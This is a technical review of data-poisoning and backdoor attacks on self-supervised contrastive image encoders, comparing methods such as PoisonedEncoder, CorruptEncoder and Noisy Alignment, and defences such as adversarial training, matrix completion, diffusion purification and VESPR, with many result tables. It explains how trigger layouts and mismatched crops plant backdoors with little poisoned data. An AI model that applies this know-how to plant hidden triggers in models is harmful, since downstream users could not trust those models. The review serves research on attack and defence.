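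Like contrastive poisoning (CP), these attacks exploit the alignment task. CP puts the same noise into both views of an image, whereas a targeted attack can make the two views show different things. If one crop shows a trigger and the other an aeroplane, the encoder lowers its loss by giving both crops similar features. A linear classifier that later learns to recognise aeroplanes from these features will tend to classify triggered images as aeroplanes. The attacker does not need to tamper with that classifier or its labels.

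### A trigger on images of one class

Saha, Tejankar and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning*, pasted a coloured square onto half of the images of one ImageNet-100 class, such as Rottweilers. This altered about 650 images, or 0.5% of the dataset. They pretrained encoders on the altered dataset and fitted linear classifiers to a small set of clean, labelled images. Then they pasted the square onto the test images and counted how many of the 4,950 images from other classes were misclassified as the chosen class. The table gives these counts as percentages, averaged over ten pairs of class and trigger.

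| Pretraining method | Triggered images given the target class, clean encoder (%) | The same, poisoned encoder (%) | Ordinary accuracy, clean encoder (%) | Ordinary accuracy, poisoned encoder (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo | 0.5 | 9.3 | 49.9 | 50.1 |
| BYOL | 0.3 | 29.1 | 60.0 | 61.6 |
| MSF | 0.3 | 16.8 | 59.0 | 60.1 |
| Jigsaw | 1.0 | 1.2 | 19.2 | 20.2 |
| RotNet | 1.0 | 1.3 | 20.3 | 20.3 |

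MSF is a relative of BYOL that also pulls an image towards its nearest neighbours. Jigsaw and RotNet are older methods that do not align two views. Jigsaw learns by reordering pieces of an image, and RotNet by predicting an image's rotation. The attack barely affects them, but their features are also much worse. Attack success varied widely around the averages. For BYOL, it ranged from 6% with vacuum cleaners as the target to 74% with gas masks. Each class had its own trigger, so either the class or the trigger could explain the difference.

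In an earlier version of the paper, Saha and colleagues argued that the attack worked because one crop of a dog photograph contained the trigger and the other did not, which taught the encoder to associate the trigger with dogs. They dropped this explanation after training MoCo with the trigger in only one view, which reduced the attack's success from 9.3% to 1.1%. They now think the encoder learns to detect the trigger because the trigger looks nearly the same in both views, and then associates it with Rottweilers because it appears only on them. If so, the trigger works much like class-wise CP noise.

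Other attacks could still use mismatched crops, despite the failed test. In a photograph of a Rottweiler, both crops usually show the dog, so the encoder can match them by the dog and ignore the trigger. *Data Poisoning based Backdoor Attacks to Contrastive Learning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2022) similarly argues that views from the same target-class image only weakly link the class to the trigger. A stronger attack has to keep the target class out of the crop that shows the trigger.

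### Two pictures in one image

*PoisonedEncoder* (Liu, Jia and Gong, 2022) describes an attack that does not need a trigger. The attacker picks one image, such as a particular photograph of a stop sign, and a wrong class for it, such as speed-limit signs. Each poisoned image shows the chosen image next to a picture from the wrong class. Random cropping often puts one picture in each view, so the encoder learns to give the two pictures similar features.

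Liu, Jia and Gong added 500 such images to CIFAR-10, or 1% of the dataset, and pretrained SimCLR. They repeated the experiment ten times for each of three classification tasks, with one chosen image per run:

| Task for the linear classifier | Successful runs, CIFAR-10 pretraining | Successful runs, Tiny-ImageNet pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects and animals (STL-10) | 8 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
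| Detecting face masks | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Satellite images | 5 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

Ordinary accuracy usually changed by less than one percentage point. On STL-10, for example, it fell from 71.8% to 71.5%. The attack also worked in seven of ten runs when the researchers pretrained on the full ImageNet and tested face-mask detection.

The changes in the features fit this explanation. With CIFAR-10 pretraining, the average cosine similarity between the chosen image and pictures of the wrong class rose from 0.18 without the attack to 0.69 with it. An attack adapted from semi-supervised learning, which blends the two pictures instead of placing them side by side, reached only 0.46 and succeeded less often. When the victim trained without random cropping, PoisonedEncoder succeeded in only one run in ten. But accuracy also fell to 39.1%, so this test alone cannot show that the attack works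 because of mismatched crops.

Zhang and colleagues provide a cleaner test with a backdoor attack called CorruptEncoder. Each poisoned image combines a trigger, an object of the target class and an unrelated background. They calculated how often one of two random crops would show only the object and the other only the trigger. The attack worked best with the layout that made this most likely. With 0.5% of the images poisoned and only three pictures of the target class, it succeeded on 89.9% of triggered images in one ImageNet task. Accuracy on ordinary images was 61.2%, compared with 60.8% without the attack.

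They then changed the victim's cropping so that the second crop always came from near the first. The two crops now usually showed the same part of the picture, and the attack's success rate fell from 89.9% to 0.9%. Accuracy fell only to 56.3%, so the encoder stayed mostly useful. This is good evidence that CorruptEncoder depends on the two crops showing different parts of the picture.

### Noisy Alignment

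The content surrounding the trigger in a test image can defeat the attack. If the encoder still extracts strong panda features from a panda image with a trigger on it, the classifier may label the image "panda". In *Backdooring Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning by Noisy Alignment*, Chen, Gui and colleagues (2025) therefore try to make the encoder ignore everything around the trigger.

They describe the aim by splitting a feature vector into two parts. Let $u$ be the feature vector of a target-class picture, scaled to length one, and $v$ the feature vector of the triggered panda. Then

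$$v = \alpha u + v_\perp, \qquad \cos(v,u) = \frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{\alpha^2+\lVert v_\perp\rVert^2}}$$

where $\alpha$ measures how far $v$ points towards the target class, and $v_\perp$ contains everything else, including the panda. Suppose $\alpha = 1$ and $v_\perp$ has length 2. The cosine similarity is 0.45. Doubling $\alpha$ raises it to 0.71, and so does halving $v_\perp$.

Chen, Gui and colleagues call these two changes alignment and noise compression, and say that earlier poisoning attacks pursued only alignment. The two changes overlap, though, because cosine similarity depends only on the ratio of the two parts, and once $v$ has length one, strengthening one part weakens the other. In practice, Noisy Alignment differs from the earlier attacks in its poisoned images. It puts the trigger on many unrelated pictures and pairs each with a picture of the target class, so the encoder can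 match the two crops only if it ignores the unrelated picture. Liu, Jia and Gong tried a very similar design in 2022 as an extension of PoisonedEncoder, and it succeeded on 96.5% of triggered images.

With about 650 poisoned images in ImageNet-100, again 0.5% of the dataset, Noisy Alignment succeeded on 84.8% of triggered images for MoCo, 71.4% for BYOL, 97.1% for SimSiam and 64.8% for SimCLR. Ordinary accuracy ranged from 66.5% to 79.2%, which Chen, Gui and colleagues describe as comparable to that of clean encoders. When they controlled the training pairs directly, which a real attacker could not do, the success rate was at least 96% for all four algorithms. Imperfect crops probably account for much of the difference.

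On CIFAR-10, the attack's success rate ranged from 72.6% to 85.6%. The paper also gives the poisoned share there as 0.5%, but the number of poisoned images it reports, about 2,500, is 5% of the dataset.

### How well the results hold up

Later papers retested these backdoors and got widely varying results. The table gives the percentage of triggered images that were classified as the target class. The ranges cover different algorithms or classification tasks. The last column comes from *Repurposing and Evaluating the (In)Feasibility of Dataset Poisoning enabled Watermarking*, in which Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026) poisoned 1% of CIFAR-10.

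| Attack | Original paper | Zhang and colleagues | Chen, Gui and colleagues, ImageNet-100 | Dai and colleagues, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saha and colleagues | 9 to 29 | 1 to 14 | 34 to 70 | 13 to 39 |
| PoisonedEncoder, trigger version | 97 | 44 to 77 | – | about 10 |
| CorruptEncoder | 72 to 96 | – | 20 to 55 | about 10 |
| Noisy Alignment | 65 to 97 | – | – | 88 to nearly 100 |

PoisonedEncoder and CorruptEncoder did no better than chance in the last column. Dai and colleagues attribute this to the attacks' assumption that the target class is absent from the pretraining images, since clean pictures of that class would interfere with the planted link. This cannot be the whole explanation, because CorruptEncoder still succeeded on 96.2% of triggered images in an experiment where Zhang and colleagues pretrained and tested on the same 100 classes.

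The length of training may matter too. Chen, Gui and colleagues trained for 300 epochs and found that CorruptEncoder often reached 60% to 80% success within the first 50 to 100, then weakened. They suspect that the pressure towards uniformity gradually separates the trigger from the target class. Dai and colleagues trained for 600 epochs. Noisy Alignment is the only attack in the table that has worked well in every test so far. Dai and colleagues also measured at least 85% success for it on ImageNet-100. None of the attacks they tested greatly reduced ordinary accuracy.

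### Why a backdoor needs so little data

A backdoor adds one association to an encoder that otherwise learns normally. The trigger looks unlike anything in ordinary photographs, so the clean images contain little that contradicts the association. The attacker also benefits from the clean images, because the classifier has to recognise the target class before it can mistake anything for it. Liu, Jia and Gong found that PoisonedEncoder succeeded every time for most target classes in STL-10, but only 11% of the time for dogs, and that the classifier recognised only 49.5% of ordinary dog pictures.

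An availability attack has to make the encoder bad at almost everything, so CP has to displace the features that would distinguish the classes. Each clean image weakens the attack, because the encoder can match that image's views only by their content. He, Zha and Katabi poison all training images by default, about 200 times the share that Noisy Alignment poisons on ImageNet-100.

Saha and colleagues also tried a trigger without a target class. They pasted it onto a random 5% of the ImageNet-100 images, ten times as many as in their main attack. MoCo's accuracy on triggered images fell from 46.6% to 41.7%. Its accuracy on clean images fell only from 50.3% to 49.4%, since the encoder could still learn from the rest of each altered picture.

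Because the two kinds of attack need such different things, an algorithm or defence that withstands one may fail against the other:

- BYOL was the most vulnerable of the methods that Saha and colleagues tested, yet it resisted sample-wise CP made with SimCLR better than SimCLR or MoCo did.
- Taking both crops from nearby parts of an image stops CorruptEncoder. It would probably do little against CP, whose noise covers the whole image and therefore appears in both crops anyway.
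- Saha and colleagues removed most of their backdoor by training a new encoder to imitate the poisoned one on clean images, where the trigger never appears. With CP, the features of clean images are themselves damaged, so the new encoder would copy the damage.

Contrastive encoders resist most supervised poisons, but Chen, Gui and colleagues found no such advantage against the backdoor by Saha and colleagues. On ImageNet-100, it succeeded on 24.8% of triggered images for a supervised network and on 33.9% to 70.2% for contrastive ones. On CIFAR-10, the supervised network was more vulnerable, at 80.9% compared with 40.1% to 69.2% for the contrastive ones. *An Embarrassingly Simple Backdoor Attack on Self-supervised Learning* (2022), whose attack hides its trigger in faint colour patterns, also concludes that the two kinds of learning are comparably vulnerable to backdoors. It suggests that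 learning to ignore augmentations, which helps against adversarial examples, may make backdoors easy to plant.

Backdoors could also help a data owner show that a scraper had used their data. Dai and colleagues propose adding triggers to a small share of a dataset before release, then querying a suspect model with triggered images. Even a weak backdoor makes the features of these images cluster together, whatever else the images show, and a statistical test can detect this clustering. The triggers would not stop the scraper from training a good encoder.

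## Partial poisoning and defences

Owners can rarely poison every image that a scraper trains on. A scraper who suspects poison can also alter the images before training, or start from an encoder that someone else trained on clean images.

### Accuracy by poisoned fraction

He, Zha and Katabi trained SimCLR on CIFAR-10 with contrastive poison (CP) added to only some of the images. For comparison, they trained it on the clean images alone. The table gives accuracy in percent.

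| Share of images poisoned | Sample-wise CP | Class-wise CP | Clean images alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 44.9 | 68.0 | – |
| 90% | 59.1 | 76.5 | 70.6 |
| 80% | 72.2 | 80.7 | 78.6 |
| 50% | 83.7 | 86.4 | 85.2 |
| 20% | 88.1 | 89.5 | 87.9 |
| 5% | 89.6 | 89.8 | 89.5 |

When 90% of the images carry sample-wise CP, the victim would gain 11.5 points by discarding them, so the poison actively harms training. This gain falls to 6.4 points at 80% and 1.5 at 50%, and disappears by 20%. With class-wise CP, by contrast, the encoder always learns slightly more with the poisoned images than without them.

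The last row is a little odd. SimCLR reaches 91.8% on the full clean dataset, so losing 5% of the images apparently lowers accuracy by 2.3 points, while losing another 15% lowers it by only 1.6. The training settings may have differed, so comparisons within the table are safer than comparisons with the full dataset.

Attacks that use supervised losses fade faster. Wang, Zhu and Gao tested AUE and AAP, their error-minimising and error-maximising attacks computed under contrastive augmentations:

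| Share of images poisoned | AUE, supervised | AUE, SimCLR | Targeted AAP, supervised | Targeted AAP, SimCLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 18.9 | 52.4 | 9.2 | 39.1 |
| 95% | 75.6 | 69.7 | 82.1 | 76.8 |
| 90% | 82.2 | 74.5 | 86.6 | 82.1 |
| 80% | 87.6 | 79.7 | 89.8 | 85.5 |

Just 2,500 clean images raise supervised accuracy under AUE from 18.9% to 75.6%. Some of SimCLR's recovery may come from the linear probe. Wang, Zhu and Gao normally fit the probe to the victim's own training set, which includes clean labelled images when poisoning is partial, and a clean probe is known to reduce the damage from AUE and AAP. He, Zha and Katabi used a clean probe throughout, so a poisoned probe never added to the damage they measured for CP.

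Halving AUE's noise budget to 4/255 helps SimCLR about as much as leaving 5% of the images clean, but it helps supervised training far less than those clean images do. An owner worried about supervised training therefore loses far more by leaving a few images unpoisoned than by halving the noise. Untargeted AAP works best against SimCLR at 4/255, holding it to 59.8%, but supervised training then reaches 58.5%.

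### The gradient argument

In January 2026, Liu, Chen and Zhang argued that supervised poisons neither help nor hinder learning from clean images. They tested eight such poisons, including their own, made with a linear classifier. Supervised accuracy on CIFAR-10 stayed between 88.7% and 90.6% with half the training images poisoned, and between 70.4% and 82.5% with 90% poisoned.

Their explanation starts from the training loss. Let $\alpha$ be the poisoned share, $L_u$ the average loss on poisoned images and $L_c$ the average loss on clean ones. The network minimises $\alpha L_u + (1-\alpha)L_c$. For a small learning rate $\eta$, one step of gradient descent changes the clean loss by approximately

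$$\Delta L_c = -\eta\left[\alpha\,\nabla L_c\cdot\nabla L_u + (1-\alpha)\lVert\nabla L_c\rVert^2\right]$$

If the two gradients are at right angles, their dot product is zero, and only $-\eta(1-\alpha)\lVert\nabla L_c\rVert^2$ remains. The clean loss then falls as it would if the model trained on the clean images alone with the learning rate multiplied by $1-\alpha$. With 90% of the images poisoned, each step reduces the clean loss by a tenth as much, but a pass through the full dataset takes ten times as many steps as a pass through the clean images.

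Liu, Chen and Zhang checked the right-angle assumption by measuring the cosine similarity between the gradients of clean and poisoned batches. Across the eight poisons, it ranged from 0.62 to 0.73 at the start of training. After one epoch it was above 0.99 for five of them, and after ten epochs it was between −0.09 and 0.01 for all eight. The assumption therefore fails early in training, when learning from poisoned images also helps with clean ones. The measurements also come from networks trained on poisoned data, whereas the argument concerns mixtures of clean and poisoned data.

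The gradients may not need to be at right angles. Once a network fits the poison, its loss on poisoned images is close to zero and their gradient is tiny, whatever its direction. Huang and colleagues gave a similar explanation in 2021 for sample-wise error-minimising noise.

The poisoned images seem to improve training slightly. With 90% of the data poisoned by Liu, Chen and Zhang's method, a supervised network reached 74.8% accuracy, compared with 68.8% when trained on the clean images alone. Class-wise CP gave SimCLR almost the same gain. Poisoning only one class caused most of the damage within that class, which helps an owner who controls all the pictures of one person or product.

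The argument does not apply to SimCLR, because it requires each image's loss to depend on that image alone. In SimCLR, the poisoned images are negatives for the clean ones, so they change the clean images' loss. Suppose a batch of 512 has about 51 clean images. The encoder can tell a clean image from the 461 poisoned ones by the absence of noise, and needs the picture's content only to tell it from the other 50. If the victim trains on clean images alone, the encoder has to use content to distinguish all 512, which probably forces it to learn more. This could explain the harm from sample-wise CP. Repeating the experiment with BYOL, which has no negatives, would help test this.

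### Defences tested with contrastive victims

Two papers tested defences with SimCLR on CIFAR-10. In the table, the CP figures come from He, Zha and Katabi, and the rest come from Wang, Zhu and Gao. TUE is the version of CP with a penalty that sorts the noise by class.

| Defence | CP, sample-wise | CP, class-wise | TUE | AUE | AAP, targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.9 | 68.0 | 48.1 | 52.4 | 39.1 |
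| Cutout | 47.7 | 75.0 | 49.6 | 51.8 | 37.9 |
| Light random noise | 54.1 | 90.3 | 70.0 | 60.5 | 62.4 |
| Light blur | 47.8 | 87.9 | 79.3 | 69.1 | 76.7 |
| Adversarial training | 79.3 | 82.3 | 80.1 | 80.9 | 78.4 |
| Matrix completion | 85.6 | 88.2 | – | – | – |
| Diffusion purification | – | – | 83.0 | 83.1 | 80.8 |

**Noise, blur and Cutout.** Cutout blanks out a square of the image, which does little because the poison also covers the rest. Random noise hides fine patterns and blur smooths them away. Both nearly restore accuracy under class-wise CP but barely help under sample-wise CP. Stronger settings also damage the picture. Noise eight times as strong raises accuracy under sample-wise CP to 73.6%, but lowers it from 90.3% to 73.6% under class-wise CP. Heavy blur gives only about 60% in both cases. The scraper does not know which poison the owner used, so no single setting is safe.

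**Adversarial training** teaches the encoder to give stable features despite small changes chosen to raise its loss. A clean image lies within 8/255 of its poisoned copy, so an encoder that is stable over that distance should treat them alike. Accuracy is near 80% for every poison in the table, which suggests that the limit comes mostly from the training method. Supervised learners show the same limit. In Liu, Chen and Zhang's tests, adversarial training at 8/255 gave 80.6% on clean images and 79.3% on images with their poison.

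Adversarial training needs a large enough perturbation budget to work as a defence. On data poisoned with robust error-minimising noise, which was designed to withstand adversarial training, a supervised network reached only 29.0% accuracy with a budget of 2/255 and 42.8% with 4/255, but 82.7% with 8/255.

**Matrix completion.** He, Zha and Katabi proposed this defence, which treats an image as a table of numbers with gaps to fill:

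1. Drop each pixel with probability 0.25.
2. Break the incomplete table into simple patterns with a singular value decomposition, which writes it as $\sum_i \sigma_i u_i v_i^\top$. Each term is one column of numbers times one row, and the singular value $\sigma_i$ measures its size.
3. Discard the smaller half of the singular values and rebuild the image from the rest.

The large terms mostly describe the broad layout of the picture. For instance, a 32 by 32 colour channel with the value 128 everywhere has a single term of size 4,096. Random noise of plus or minus 8 spreads over all 32 terms, none much larger than 90. Discarding small terms therefore removes fine detail, which probably includes part of the poison. The random gaps also differ between views, which makes it harder to match the views by their noise.

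Matrix completion gives the best result against sample-wise CP, about six points below clean training. But the owner made the CP noise without expecting this defence. CP already adapts to cropping and greying by backpropagating through them, and an owner might be able to do the same with matrix completion.

In **diffusion purification**, the scraper adds enough random noise to mask the poison, then uses a diffusion model, an image generator trained to remove noise, to restore the picture. Wang, Zhu and Gao tested a version called AVATAR and found it the best defence overall against their attacks. Accuracy was 80% to 83% with SimCLR and 85% to 88% with supervised training. Wang, Ni and colleagues point out that such methods need a lot of extra data. A scraper with enough clean pictures to train a diffusion model may have less need for the poisoned ones, though this doesn't apply if a suitable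 model is already available to download.

Researchers continue to work on both purification and protective noise that resists it. *BridgePure* (2024) argues that a limited leak from a protection system can be enough to break the protection. *Latent Diffusion Unlearning* (2025) computes protective noise in a diffusion model's internal representation of the image, and reports that this noise withstands purification better than earlier noise. The noise is meant to stop image generators from imitating a subject, so its effect on contrastive training is unknown.

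### Greyscale, compression and UEraser

The results for these defences cover only supervised victim models. Liu, Chen and Zhang found that converting images to greyscale raised accuracy under error-minimising noise from 24.8% to 89.2%, slightly above the 88.8% for clean greyscale images. Greyscale conversion alone can therefore remove this poison. Huang, Styborski and colleagues could not establish this because they tested greyscale conversion and compression together. Greyscale conversion does almost nothing against targeted error-maximising noise (19.4% accuracy) or AUE (18.2%).

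JPEG compression works on more poisons because it rounds away fine detail in small blocks. With very low-quality compression, supervised accuracy ranged from 74.6% to 83.4% across the eight poisons Liu, Chen and Zhang tested, compared with 83.9% for clean images. In Wang, Zhu and Gao's tests, compression raised accuracy to 84.9% under AUE and 84.3% under targeted AAP.

UEraser draws several strong augmentations of each image and trains on the one with the highest loss. Its strongest version restored accuracy to 93.2% under TUE but only to 72.8% under AUE. AUE was already computed under strong augmentation, which may be why UEraser works less well against it.

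A scraper could easily compress images before running SimCLR. Sample-wise CP barely harms supervised learners, so the supervised results give little indication of how well compression would work against it.

### VESPR

Contrastive training defends against most supervised poisons but fails against CP and some others. *Exploiting Supervised Poison Vulnerability to Strengthen Self-Supervised Defense* (Styborski, Lyu and colleagues, 2024) proposes a method called VESPR to address these failures. A supervised classifier learns the poison quickly, so VESPR uses the classifier's gradient to locate it.

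VESPR gives the encoder $f$ two heads, a projection head $g$ for the contrastive loss and a linear classifier $c$. Each training step works as follows:

1. Make two augmented views of each image, $x$ and $x^+$.
2. Find a small change to $x$ that makes the classifier do as badly as possible on the image's label $y$:
$$\delta^* = \arg\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le 4/255}\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}\left(c(f(x+\delta)),y\right)$$
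3. Train the encoder and both heads on the altered view, using a weighted sum of the contrastive loss and cross-entropy.

If the classifier relies on the poison, the change in step 2 should mask it. The contrastive loss must then match a view with masked poison to one with intact poison, which favours relying on the picture's content.

The table gives accuracy on ImageNet-100 in percent. "Both losses" is VESPR without step 2.

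| Poison | Supervised | Supervised, adversarial training | SimCLR | Both losses | VESPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.7 | 69.8 | 71.0 | 79.7 | 74.8 |
| CP | 57.5 | 48.8 | 14.8 | 58.4 | 54.4 |
| CUDA (class-wise blurring) | 6.1 | 36.3 | 26.1 | 21.8 | 45.2 |
| Error-maximising | 8.2 | 42.9 | 41.8 | 28.8 | 48.7 |
| Error-minimising | 6.3 | 43.3 | 50.0 | 56.7 | 49.3 |
| Robust error-minimising | 14.2 | 57.3 | 65.3 | 70.0 | 70.4 |
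| Synthetic separable noise | 6.6 | 28.9 | 62.1 | 52.4 | 56.3 |
| One-pixel shortcut | 51.0 | 52.6 | 62.2 | 70.1 | 63.3 |

VESPR's lowest accuracy against any poison in the table is 45.2%, while every other method falls below 30% for at least one. On CIFAR-10 its lowest is 80.3%, compared with 66.6% for SimCLR. VESPR is a good choice for a scraper who does not know which poison the owner used, although other methods do better against several individual poisons.

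Against CP, the improvement over SimCLR comes from the labels. Training with both losses but without the adversarial step reaches 58.4%, four points more than VESPR, and plain supervised training reaches 57.5%. The clean row is also a misleading reference for CP, because Styborski and colleagues poisoned only a fifth of ImageNet-100 and trained on that fifth alone to save computing time. They did the same for the ordinary error-minimising and error-maximising noise.

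The adversarial step matters most for CUDA, where it raises accuracy from 21.8% to 45.2%. Replacing it with random noise gives 24.0%, and computing the change from the contrastive loss instead of the classifier gives 36.6%. These results support the idea that a poisoned classifier is a useful guide to the poison.

VESPR needs labels for all training images, so it does not help someone who has scraped an unlabelled collection. The seven poisons tested do not include TUE, AUE and AAP, which target supervised and contrastive training together and would be a harder test for a method that combines the two losses.

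### Victims who start from a pretrained encoder

A scraper can avoid much of the problem by downloading an encoder trained on clean images and using the poisoned data only for a later task. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2024) tested error-minimising noise against this approach in *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Feature Extractors*. Here the encoder was trained with SimCLR on clean CIFAR-10 images, and the figures are CIFAR-10 accuracies in percent.

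| Victim | Clean labelled images | Poisoned labelled images |
|---|---|---|
| Random starting weights | 94.8 | 19.9 |
| Pretrained encoder, all layers trainable | 95.2 | 68.8 |
| Pretrained encoder, frozen | 89.7 | 82.2 |

The result for the frozen encoder is striking because Lu and colleagues computed the noise against that same encoder. A linear classifier already fits most of the clean features, so error-minimising noise may have little loss left to remove. The result was similar for a frozen encoder trained on ImageNet with MoCo, where accuracy fell from 93.0% to 85.2%.

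Lu and colleagues also tried adding new poisoned images to the labelled data, with full knowledge of the frozen SimCLR encoder. Adding 1,500 images with no limit on their appearance cut accuracy from 89.7% to 60.2%, but the images looked like noise and would be easy to filter. When the images had to resemble real photographs, the same attack lowered accuracy only to 87.2%. A better method, which first chose harmful features and then searched for images that would produce them, lowered accuracy to 83.4%.

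Two papers from 2026 tested how the protection depends on the pretrained layers. Wang, Ni and colleagues found that the early layers matter most. Freezing the first two blocks of a pretrained ResNet-18 removed most of the effect of autoregressive noise, but freezing the last two left accuracy at 12.4%. Owners can compute noise against pretrained weights, but it transfers poorly to a victim with different ones. *When Priors Backfire* replaced pretrained layers with random ones, and the poison's effect grew as more layers were replaced.

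Poisons that work across training algorithms, such as TUE, are not necessarily more effective against pretrained models. In *When Priors Backfire*, an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-18 with all layers trainable reached 84.1% accuracy after training on clean CIFAR-10 images and 82.7% after training on images with TUE noise. Error-minimising noise lowered accuracy to 61.8%.

The paper's own attack, BAIT, makes the network follow the noise instead of the content of the picture. In one step, the owner trains a pretrained network to give poisoned images their correct labels. In the next, the owner puts the noise for cats on a picture of a dog and adjusts the noise until the network answers "cat". The wrong class is first the one the network most easily confuses with the right one, then a random one, and finally the least similar one. BAIT reduced the pretrained ResNet-18's accuracy to 14.4% on CIFAR-10,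 and from 55.7% to 20.8% on CIFAR-100.

These experiments all use labels to train the victim on the poisoned images. CP might do more damage if a scraper instead continued contrastive training from a clean encoder, since the alignment task would again reward learning the noise. But the encoder would start with features that already match views by their content, so there would be less loss left to reduce by learning the noise.

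## Whether contrastive learning is more robust or only harder to attack

He, Zha and Katabi, who introduced contrastive poison (CP), also claim that contrastive learning is "more robust to indiscriminate data poisoning than supervised learning". They argue that a victim can evade all earlier attacks on supervised learning by training an encoder contrastively and then fitting a linear classifier with the labels. Liu, Backes and Zhang make a similar claim about attacks designed to harm both kinds of training.

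The evidence mostly supports the view that contrastive learning seems more robust only because most poisons so far were made for a different loss. There is less support for the view that contrastive training limits the damage any poison can do, although contrastive learners do keep an advantage on CIFAR-10.

### The case for robustness

Liu, Backes and Zhang base their claim on attacks designed to transfer. The table gives their accuracies in percent, with the range across SimCLR, MoCo, BYOL and SimSiam. TUE adapts CP to sort its noise by class, and AUE and AAP are supervised attacks computed with contrastive augmentations.

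| Attack | CIFAR-10, supervised | CIFAR-10, contrastive | CIFAR-100, supervised | CIFAR-100, contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TUE | 29.4 | 47.0 to 88.3 | 1.3 | 51.7 to 55.4 |
| AUE | 22.2 | 27.0 to 64.8 | 3.4 | 60.8 to 63.2 |
| AAP, targeted | 10.4 | 42.9 to 48.6 | 7.2 | 18.3 to 21.4 |
| AAP, untargeted | 35.6 | 37.8 to 41.6 | – | – |
| Transferable Poisoning | 37.3 | 15.6 to 38.6 | 9.5 | 14.8 to 16.5 |

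The contrastive algorithm beats supervised training in 55 of 60 such comparisons over all four of their datasets, and in 80 of 84 in the tests by Wang, Zhu and Gao. Many of these comparisons share a poison, so they are not independent, but the pattern is clear. It is also a little stronger than it looks from the raw numbers, because supervised training usually starts from a higher clean accuracy.

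Supervised poisons have much simpler patterns than the noise that poisons SimCLR, which He, Zha and Katabi take as a sign that contrastive learning is harder to poison. Running times also suggest this. On a DGX A100 system, Liu, Backes and Zhang needed 0.2 hours to make error-minimising noise for CIFAR-10 and 39.4 hours to make CP with BYOL.

### A head start from clean images

In the most striking comparison in He, Zha and Katabi's paper, error-maximising noise reduces a supervised network to 8.7% accuracy but leaves SimCLR at 81.5%. But they fit SimCLR's linear classifier to clean images, which on CIFAR-10 are apparently the same 50,000 training images without the poison. A victim who had those images could train a supervised network on them and ignore the poisoned copies.

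A fairer comparison would give the supervised network some clean images too, as Sandoval-Segura and colleagues did when they refitted its last layer. The refitted network reached 70.0% accuracy under targeted error-maximising noise, which narrows the gap to SimCLR from 73 points to about 12. Under error-minimising noise it reached only 39.6%, compared with 91.3% for SimCLR. The clean images therefore account for much of SimCLR's apparent robustness to error-maximising noise, but not to error-minimising noise.

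### Where the ranking reverses

Several poisons harm SimCLR more than they harm supervised training:

| Poison | Victim's data and network | Supervised (%) | SimCLR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample-wise CP | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 94.5 | 38.7 |
| Sample-wise CP | A fifth of ImageNet-100, ResNet-18 | 57.5 | 18.8 |
| Untargeted error-maximising | CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 42.7 | 11.1 |
| Untargeted AAP | CIFAR-10, VGG-19 | 43.5 | 18.0 |
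| Transferable Poisoning, 16/255 budget | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 32.7 | 23.3 |

The second row comes from Huang, Styborski and colleagues, the last from Liu, Backes and Zhang, and the others from Wang, Zhu and Gao.

The CP results are expected, since CP targets a contrastive loss. The CIFAR-100 result is more informative because the owner computed the noise with an ordinary supervised loss, and the noise still did more harm to all four contrastive algorithms, which ended between 9.8% and 14.0%.

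The ranking can also change with the victim's network. Wang, Zhu and Gao made untargeted AAP with a ResNet-18 and trained five architectures on the same poisoned CIFAR-10 images:

| Victim's network | Supervised (%) | SimCLR (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 29.7 | 32.3 |
| ResNet-50 | 33.2 | 38.4 |
| VGG-19 | 43.5 | 18.0 |
| DenseNet-121 | 37.5 | 31.3 |
| MobileNetV2 | 27.8 | 19.9 |

SimCLR does better with the two ResNets and worse with the other three. The contrastive loss is the same in every row, so it can't by itself determine which learner is more robust.

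Whether SimCLR is more robust than supervised training also depends on the perturbation budget, which a test at a single budget would miss. Under Transferable Poisoning at 4/255, SimCLR reaches 54.5% and supervised training 50.8%, but SimCLR is slightly behind at 8/255 and more than nine points behind at 16/255.

On ImageNet-100, AUE leaves almost nothing to rank. Supervised training reaches 5.1% and the contrastive algorithms between 4.7% and 7.5%.

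### Matched and mismatched attacks

Error-minimising noise and CP are made the same way but with different losses, so comparing them is a good way to separate the effect of the learner from the effect of how well the attack matches it. These are Liu, Backes and Zhang's CIFAR-10 accuracies in percent. Supervised contrastive learning trains with both labels and strong augmentation.

| Victim | No poison | Supervised error-minimising noise | CP made with SimCLR |
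|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 94.6 | 18.5 | 93.8 |
| SimCLR | 91.2 | 88.8 | 38.7 |
| Supervised contrastive learning | 94.8 | 89.0 | 94.2 |

SimCLR loses 2.4 points when trained on data poisoned to attack supervised learning, and supervised learning loses 0.8 points when trained on data poisoned to attack SimCLR. If the first result shows that contrastive learning is robust to supervised poisons, then the second shows that supervised learning is robust to contrastive ones.

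The first two poisons do little harm to supervised contrastive learning because neither was made for its combination of labels and augmentation. It therefore looks like the most robust of the three methods, but targeted AAP, which combines labels with strong augmentation, reduces its accuracy to 25.2%, and AUE reduces it to 32.8%.

Accuracy still differs when each learner is trained on the poison made for it, at 18.5% for supervised training and 38.7% for SimCLR. Comparing them under the strongest attack on each is a better test of the learners themselves. The table gives the lowest accuracy for each learner in the two papers' main comparisons, all at the 8/255 budget.

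| Dataset and source | Guessing | Supervised | SimCLR | MoCo | BYOL | SimSiam |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Wang, Zhu and Gao | 10 | 2.3 | 31.4 | 23.2 | 35.5 | 29.2 |
| CIFAR-10, Liu, Backes and Zhang | 10 | 6.9 | 35.4 | 31.0 | 38.6 | 15.6 |
| CIFAR-100, Wang, Zhu and Gao | 1 | 1.0 | 6.7 | 9.8 | 10.1 | 4.1 |
| CIFAR-100, Liu, Backes and Zhang | 1 | 1.3 | 8.2 | 5.6 | 11.0 | 4.7 |
| ImageNet-100, Wang, Zhu and Gao | 1 | 5.1 | 5.2 | 6.2 | 7.5 | 4.7 |

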